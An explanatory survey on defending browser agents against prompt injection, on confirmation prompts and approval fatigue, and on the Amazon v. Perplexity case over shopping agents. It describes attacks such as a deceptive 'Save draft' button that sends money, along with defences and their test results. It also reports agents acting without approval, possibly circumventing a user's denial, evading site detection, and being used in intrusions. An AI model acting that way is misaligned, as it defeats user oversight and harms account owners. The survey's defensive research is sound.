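During ordinary tasks, SPIDES made an average of 1.84 approval requests per completed task, and the researchers approved every request. The attack tests assumed a user who rejects every request that an attacker has influenced. Real users will sometimes click "Approve" without thinking, so the 0% attack success rate is a best case.

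The extra cost comes mainly from the quarantined model. Zverev and colleagues estimate that each task costs $0.37–$1.42, about twice as much as with an undefended agent. They report the overhead in tokens and dollars but don't report how much time it adds.

### Labels without the site owner's help

SPIDES and ceLLMate both depend on extra work by site owners. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15–30 selectors to mark all the untrusted content on each of three large sites, which suggests the work is manageable. But Meng and colleagues doubt that sites will soon offer agents named functions, because most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. The same objection applies to their own sitemaps.

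Software can try to infer the labels instead. Nikolić and colleagues gave a language model a page's structure with the text removed. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but it missed 5.8% of them on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab. Such misses matter because one wrongly labelled element raised the success rate of attacks against masking from 0% to 6%, according to Iqbal.

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) reduces this danger by showing the labelling model one button or link at a time, along with only the parts of the page that contain it. The model decides from these alone whether the task requires the element, so a stranger's comment elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. In a sample of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real pages, only 1.2% contained something an agent could click or fill in, and most of those came after a structural clue such as a "Reviews"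 heading.

In the example, Prismata would probably disable the "Forward" button on the webmail site, because the task doesn't require it. It might also disable "Accept" if the calendar places that button inside the stranger's invitation, because Prismata lets an agent read untrusted sections but not click in them.

Prismata reduced the success rate of three kinds of pop-up attack from an average of 85.5% to 0.7%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. The underlying agent was weak, so these figures are weak evidence of how much performance a more capable agent would lose.

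Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element and calls the model separately for each one. Whatever the stranger writes can affect only the decision about the element that contains it. Plain text has nothing to click, so the invitation's description can't cause a click on "Forward". But INTACT would treat the invitation as the calendar site's own content, so it wouldn't require approval before the agent clicked a link inside it. INTACT's planner also can't compare two elements, so it couldn't check for clashes.

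Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with added attacks and instructed the model to obey injected text. Attacks got through the planner 12.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a planner that saw the whole page, and INTACT would still have asked the user before acting on any that got through. The cost per task roughly doubled. Planning typically took 83 seconds instead of 2.5, although Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds.

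Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted only 3.7% of tasks. This figure is probably too optimistic, because a language model judged the plans and no agent carried them out. The judge also rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary planner.

### Guarantees and usefulness

Earlier deterministic defences reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to the defences. In practice, they argue, an undefended agent should stop for approval before every important action, while an agent with reliable rules has to stop only when those rules can't establish that the action is safe.

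They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes without any approval. With the small model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks this way, while Prudentia, an agent that knows the security rules and takes them into account when planning, completed 59.1%.

Prudentia also blocked every attack on WASP, a browser benchmark, without asking for approval, and it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the user's tasks on WASP are only to comment on a post or upvote it, which the agent can do without reading what a stranger has written. The invitation task is harder because the decision depends on the stranger's text. For tasks like this, the SPIDES results suggest that users can keep most of an agent's usefulness if they approve some of its actions.

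### Agents that write their own code

None of these designs has a published test on an agent that writes its own browser code. Most of them exclude such agents or prevent them from running code:

| Design | What the agent reads | What it can do | Code written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Content from permitted sites | Click, type and navigate | Parker doesn't mention it |
| ceLLMate | Any view of the page | Act within web pages | Excludes developer tools |
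| Content masking | Pages with placeholders | Click, type and navigate | Not tested |
| SPIDES | Accessibility snapshots | Call selected Playwright functions | Always blocked |
| Prismata | A filtered accessibility tree | Choose from a fixed list of actions | Excluded |
| INTACT | One element at a time | Click, type or select | Excluded |

SPIDES blocks code because the harness can't determine beforehand what a program will do. A short script could read a private email, change an account and send data to another site in one step. Prismata's security argument depends on a fixed list of actions for the same reason. A design that hides text from the model must also prevent the model's code from reading that text in the original page.

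Blocking code makes direct control much less useful. An agent under SPIDES couldn't write a loop that visits 30 suppliers, or a script that reads a price and clicks within milliseconds. SPIDES would also have stopped the agent in Browser Harness from writing its own upload function.

ceLLMate's approach seems the easiest to adapt, because code that runs in a page still has to send requests to change anything on a site's server. Its 12 attack scripts were automated browser programs, but the researchers wrote them in advance, so they don't show what a model could do if it tried to get around the limits. An agent like the one in Browser Harness also runs Python on the user's computer. Its code could contact a website without going through the browser, and ceLLMate's extension would never see the request.

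Meng and colleagues note that a firewall or proxy could check traffic outside the browser. This would be harder for an agent to avoid, but such tools usually make only coarse distinctions and may affect the user's other programs. For example, a proxy that allows the whole webmail site might not distinguish reading an email from forwarding it.

Another approach lets the model write programs that can call only approved functions, and checks every call. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for agents with named tools, works roughly this way. But according to Villa and Tan, it requires the model to plan all its actions in advance and struggles with web tasks in which the next step depends on what a page contains.

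## What a person can see and approve: the Verifiable Action Card

When the rules in Chrome or SPIDES can't establish that an action is safe, the agent asks the user to approve it before acting. This request, called a confirmation prompt, protects the user only if it accurately describes the action and the user reads it.

### When browser agents ask

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three approval modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website or refuse. An older version of the side panel asks the user to approve a plan listing the sites and steps instead. In auto mode, the default in the newer panel, Claude asks only when necessary. The third mode skips approvals and automatic checks.

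OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes two separate permissions. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, and it asks again in the chat before an action that is hard to reverse or commits the user to something. Chrome's "auto browse" feature shows the user a plan before it starts, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists the later steps that should trigger a prompt:

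| Product | Asks before | Refuses or may hand back to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, in every mode | Changing permission settings, granting authorizations, entering sensitive information | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions |
| Chrome auto browse | Sending messages, submitting forms, changing data, scheduling events, opening sensitive financial or health sites | Final payments, terms of service, new accounts |
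| ChatGPT cloud browser | Visiting new sites, confirming bookings, making payments | Steps that the site or OpenAI doesn't allow |

In the kettle example, Claude should stop before the purchase, Chrome may ask the user to complete the payment, and ChatGPT should ask for approval in the chat. These are design goals, though, and Google warns that Gemini might still buy something without permission.

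Some prompts give more detail. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* covers tools that websites offer through WebMCP. Before ChatGPT shares sensitive information through these tools, it explains what it will send, where and why. It asks for permission immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the site.

The settings don't always work as their names suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with a permission set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, didn't let users set any permissions for its remote browser. Michael and Roesner conclude that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can't inspect or control.

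### A prompt that the page can shape

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, address a weakness in the prompts themselves. The software often describes an action using a button's label or the model's own summary. The website writes the label, and text on the page can influence the summary. Irshad and colleagues express this as

$$\sigma = f(\ell, m)$$

where σ is the description the user sees, ℓ is the label and *m* is text from the model. Neither input has to match what the action will do. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this "Lies-in-the-Loop".

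In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's "Save draft" button actually sends 5,000 to an attacker's account. The user sees a prompt to approve "Save draft", reads it carefully, and unknowingly authorizes the theft.

The proposed card uses a different description:

$$\sigma = g(\theta(a), I)$$

Here θ(*a*) stands for the actual details of action *a*, such as its recipient and amount, and *I* is the user's instruction. The website still supplies the form, but the card shows the data the form will send, not its button's label.

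### How the card works

The harness first marks everything the model reads as coming from the user or from the page. When the model requests an action, ordinary code checks whether the action would submit a form or send something, regardless of the button's label. If so, the code reads the destination site, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form.

The code then compares these details with the user's instruction. It marks the action as high-risk if the instruction doesn't mention an outside recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information.

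The browser shows the results on a card in its own interface, outside the web page, so the page can't hide or add anything. "Deny" is the default choice, and high-risk actions carry a warning. For the false draft, the card would show a transfer of 5,000, the attacker's address and a note that these details came from the page.

If the user approves, the software checks the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser and cancels the action if either has changed. This could stop a $48 kettle order from becoming a $56 one while the user reads the card, as long as the request contains the price.

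However, the comparison with the user's instruction is crude. If someone asks for a kettle under $50, the published rule would mark a $48 order as high-risk because the instruction doesn't mention $48. The rules for recognizing a submission also mainly cover standard web forms, so they might miss an order button that works through a script, and no card would appear.

### What the evaluation shows

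Irshad and colleagues built the card into a working browser agent and tested it on 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were ordinary tasks. They ran 293 valid trials with five models and a smaller separate set with GPT-4.1. The main results were:

| Approval method | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Prompts per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
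| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without the marking of page content | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The ordinary prompt barely helped, while the card stopped every attack with almost no effect on ordinary tasks. Marking page content for the model did not change the attack success rate, so the protection came from reading the form and checking the action.

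But a simple program, not a person, played the user, and in the card condition it rejected every action marked high-risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software flagged or cancelled every harmful action in the test, not that people would reject them. In the ordinary tasks, the user had supplied any outside recipient or amount in advance, so the test couldn't measure how often the card would wrongly flag an order like the kettle.

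The test was also small. If the researchers divided the trials evenly, the card faced only about 40 attacks, and zero successes in 40 independent trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7.5%. The paper is inconsistent about its scope. It reports that the final check stopped a page that changed the recipient after approval, but elsewhere leaves systematic tests of such changes to future work.

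### Accurate details help people, but not enough

A study with real participants tests part of the card's premise. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an agent. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions:

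| What the person saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the original instruction and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

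The interface that showed exact details is the closest match to the Verifiable Action Card, though it lacked the card's risk warning. People who used it still approved 43% of the harmful actions. The study is small, and the difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance.

An action can look harmless on its own. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are correct, so a reviewer who saw only these facts on the card would notice nothing wrong. The reviewer also needs to know how the agent made the file.

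### How often people approve without reading

People stop paying attention after many prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." The best usage data come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

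Most of the requests are probably safe, so the 97% doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People may also approve an action because they like it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved these seven 40% of the time, but the rate varied widely, with 88% approval for a call to the airport to confirm a flight and 35% for reading private messages.

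Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed everything. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan didn't assign everyone in the rules group at random, so the exact difference is uncertain. But the study gives little reason to expect that a settings page will solve the problem.

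*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports, from a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, that users may not realize their attention has slipped. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which concerns software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than trust. It also raises the question of what "deny" means if the agent can then reach the same result another way.

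### Fewer prompts and automatic screening

One answer is to ask about larger decisions, as Chrome's plans and the older Claude panel do. The 39% rejection rate suggests people do examine plans, but a plan can't describe a page the agent hasn't seen yet. Approving a whole website also reduces the number of prompts, but the approval covers both harmless and harmful actions there.

Another answer is to have a model screen the actions. In an Anthropic experiment, the company's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and missed only six that testers stopped. Having a person review everything the check allowed would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89% to just under 90%. Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default in most of its apps.

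These figures come from a company promoting the feature and concern coding commands, not purchases or messages in a browser, but they are still strong evidence that routine human approval is a weak safeguard. Screening by a model doesn't fix this weakness if the model refers doubtful cases to the user. In one of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them.

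### What the agent leaves behind

A supervisor who misses a prompt may still find the mistake afterwards, if the record shows it. Companies keep different records. Chrome's browsing history marks the sites Gemini visited but doesn't show what it did there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says that the withdrawn product kept its screenshots with the conversation but left individual actions out of the compliance logs for businesses. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* says that the company stores no separate, complete record of its coding agent's actions in Chrome, only what enters the conversation, such as screenshots, page text and tool calls.

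The way an agent controls the browser also affects how readable its record can be. No published study appears to have compared the four kinds of record below, so the last column is an inference:

| Method | What the record can contain | What a non-programmer could probably follow |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and clicks | Pictures of the page and the position of each click | Each step, but a long task may produce a hundred pictures |
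| Named tool calls | The name, details and result of each call | Most of it if the names are plain, such as "place order", but little if they are only "click e12" |
| Scripts | Code and its output | Perhaps the output, but rarely the code |
| Decision models | The options, the chosen action and its probability | What the agent did, but not why |

Tool calls with plain names are probably the easiest to review. OpenAI's app lists the site tools that ChatGPT used, in order and by website. But a malicious site can give its tools misleading names.

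Scripts are the hardest to supervise, both before and after they run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. A short command can start a long script that the user never sees. In a browser, one approval could cover a loop that messages 30 suppliers, and the record afterward might contain only the code and the word "done".

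The Verifiable Action Card could be a model for a better record, because its software logs the recipient, amount, decision and outcome for each submission. A harness could in principle log the same details for every message a script sends, but Irshad and colleagues tested only an agent that acts one step at a time. Asking a person to approve each message in advance would be slow. At the 33 seconds per decision in Hossain and colleagues' study, 30 approvals would take about 17 minutes, which is probably longer than most people would keep reading.

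## Misuse and permission: Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

A confirmation prompt lets the user decide what an agent may do, but the website's owner may not want an agent there at all. Before the startup Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company's CEO that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Comet's shopping agent used it anyway, and Amazon sued in November 2025. The case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on AI agents under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

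### What the shop's server can see

When an agent orders a kettle in the user's own browser, the requests come from the same computer and carry the same login cookie as when the user places the order, so the shop's server can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

Comet's agent takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. According to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's server. An agent in a hosted browser, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser, is easier to recognize because it connects from the AI company's computers.

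A shop can look for signs of automation, but a customer's agent and a thief's agent may show the same signs. Suppose 1% of 100,000 agent visits are abusive, and a filter catches 95% of those but also stops 5% of the honest ones. It would block 950 abusive visits and 4,950 honest ones. If the shop lets all agents in, someone with a stolen password can use one as easily as the account's owner can.

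Journalists and researchers, like shoppers, can have a legitimate reason to automate a logged-in account. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that they study online platforms with tools that access volunteers' accounts with their permission. The institute joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in support of Perplexity because a broad reading of the hacking laws could outlaw this work too.

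### Amazon's complaint

Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Comet instead uses the customer's own account. Amazon says it first detected Comet's agent in August 2025, notified Perplexity, and then saw new versions of the browser that avoided detection.

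On October 31, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) accused the company of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Perplexity called the demand bullying and a threat to user choice. Amazon sued within days, comparing Comet to a burglar and writing that "Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025).

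Much of the complaint concerns how Comet identifies itself. With each request, a browser normally sends a "user-agent string", a short text that gives its name and version. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, which made its agent look like an ordinary customer. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon blocked the agent.

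Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it has to prove that Perplexity

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- had no authorization, or went beyond what it had,
- obtained information by doing so,
- did this to a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

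The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so a court's reading of it in a civil case also affects what counts as a crime. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) therefore asked whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime when a customer wants to use its agent on Amazon but Amazon objects.

### An injunction that never took effect

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would keep Comet's agent out while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco indicated that the decision was close but granted the order on March 9, 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon had also spent well over $5,000 on its response, including staff time to build tools that blocked Comet.

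The order would have required Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Perplexity asked the court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order proved wrong. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Chesney refused because Perplexity had based the figure on its whole market value, not on what it would lose from this one restriction.

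Chesney delayed the order for a week to allow an appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

According to a wire report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, and observed that Congress hadn't written the 1986 law with AI in mind.

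On August 4 the panel cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith concluded in the panel's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), that Amazon was unlikely to prove the first element, that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The panel didn't rule on the other four.

### Who enters the store?

Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Nobody would say that Apple enters Amazon's computers when Safari does this. Perplexity argued that its agent likewise has no intent beyond what the user directs, and that Amazon's data reaches Perplexity only after it has reached the user's own computer.

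Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide where to click. Perplexity had compared its agent to "an efficient human shopper". Perplexity's servers work out what the agent should do. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the traffic, even if that traffic passes through the user's computer.

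Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, from 2016. Power Ventures ran a service that combined a person's contacts from several social networks. It had promotional messages sent to its users' Facebook friends, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable even though its users had consented. The ruling is close to Amazon's position that a customer's permission can't override the store owner's refusal.

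Smith distinguished the older case because the court there had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether that access was authorized. Perplexity's best precedent didn't fit perfectly either, because it involved a browser extension that passively recorded what users saw on Facebook, whereas Comet's agent also navigates sites.

The panel therefore relied on the wording of the CFAA, which applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. The agent is a tool, and on the evidence so far, the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers with it. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions doesn't by itself mean that Perplexity has accessed them too.

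The rule that courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor also supported this reading. In addition, if Perplexity were committing a crime, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the panel doubted that Congress had intended that result for people doing their shopping.

The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the agent might not pick the best price or delivery option, but customers who choose to use an agent may not blame Amazon for that. On security, Amazon's expert described only one risk involving a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that it had since dealt with them.

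The ruling is persuasive as a reading of a law against computer break-ins, but it is narrow. Smith wrote that the panel did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the agent's actions under other laws. The result could also change if Perplexity turned out to have more control over the agent. The panel's reasoning depends heavily on the user's own computer making the connection, so it may not protect an agent in a hosted browser. The reasoning applies better to Browser Harness, which also works through the user's own Chrome.

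### If the user is responsible

The ruling moves legal risk towards customers. The panel noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept. The Browser Harness team also holds that users, not browsers, accept a site's terms. However, few users will have read those terms with agents in mind.

Eric Goldman, an internet law professor, discusses this problem in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If every site's terms could make a visit unlawful, people would have to check that they had permission before ordinary browsing. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and server owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

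Goldman also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. In Goldman's reading, the brokers operated the software, but RMG gave them continuing help. Courts may now have to decide the unsettled question of how much an AI company can do for its users before the law treats the company as the one acting.

### Where the case stands

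Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to restore the injunction, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court refused and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from its own servers. If the accusation is true and concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's site, it could reopen the question of access. No court has yet decided whether Amazon's terms can bind a customer who sends an agent.

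The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, collects data from customers' accounts and appears to store their login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Both statements could be true, because a company can store a password without showing it to the model. If so, the dispute is about whether customers and Amazon should trust that storage.

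### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. An agent that identifies itself also makes mistakes easier to trace. If Comet ordered 40 kettles instead of four, the shop could contact Perplexity and stop similar orders.

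But identification would also make agents easy to exclude. The appeals court noted that an honest user-agent string would have let Amazon block Comet's agent. Amazon sells its own AI agents, so it has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep competitors out. It also objects that outside agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages, though some customers might prefer to skip them.

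These are two questions, and a law could address them separately. It could require agents to identify themselves but also stop large shops from refusing an agent just because a competitor made it. Without the second rule, an agent's developer has good reason to resist the first.

The existing tools for identification are weak. Any program can send any name in its user-agent string. A site can also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors, by name if needed, to stay away from certain pages. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that this didn't help against Muse, because Muse had no name of its own for the file to list. Amazon had to rely on its Conditions of Use.

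Newer proposals use cryptographic signatures. Engineers have been developing one, Web Bot Auth, at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The agent's developer publishes a public key and keeps a matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public one. Another program can copy the agent's name, but it can't produce a valid signature without the private key. OpenAI's former ChatGPT agent signed its requests in a similar way.

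In October 2025, the payment company Visa announced a related design for shopping, the Trusted Agent Protocol. A signed message shows the shop that Visa has approved the agent and whether the agent is there to browse or to pay.

A signature shows which company's agent is visiting. It doesn't show that the person directing the agent owns the account or means well, so a shop would still need its usual fraud checks. Signing is simplest when the agent runs on the developer's servers. An agent in the user's browser would need the private key on the user's computer, where someone could steal it, or would have to ask the developer's server to sign each request. Someone who wants to deceive a site can use software that doesn't sign anything, so signing mainly helps honest developers identify their agents.

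### What people have done with agents, and what they might do

The August opinion describes Comet's users as customers who wanted an agent to do their shopping and mentions no fraud or fake accounts among them, so the lawsuit isn't evidence that they committed crimes. Amazon also claims that Perplexity placed orders through accounts it managed and that Muse scrapes customers' data. Those accusations are against the developers, and no court has ruled on them.

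In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it considered Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Browser automation was one of several tools Claude used to survey the targets. The case shows that criminals will hand much of an operation to an agent, but it is weak evidence about fraud through logged-in browsers, because most of the work didn't depend on one.

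Fake accounts and bulk buying are older than AI agents. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued a group of ticket brokers, accusing them of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to get around purchase limits. The purchases predate today's browser agents, so the case shows what some people want from automation, but it isn't evidence of what agents have added.

The security evidence in Amazon's lawsuit came mainly from researchers' demonstrations. Several of the best-known demonstrations with Comet, such as Brave's, involved prompt injection rather than misuse by the person directing the agent.

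Agents could plausibly make mass scraping and fake accounts cheaper, but that is still a forecast. At the cost Karpo reported for its agent, 10,000 tasks would cost less than $1,000 in model fees. The total cost of abuse would be higher, because sites limit how fast one account can act and may require a telephone number or a payment card. These measures apply to people, scripts and agents alike, so a shop can use them without having to tell them apart.
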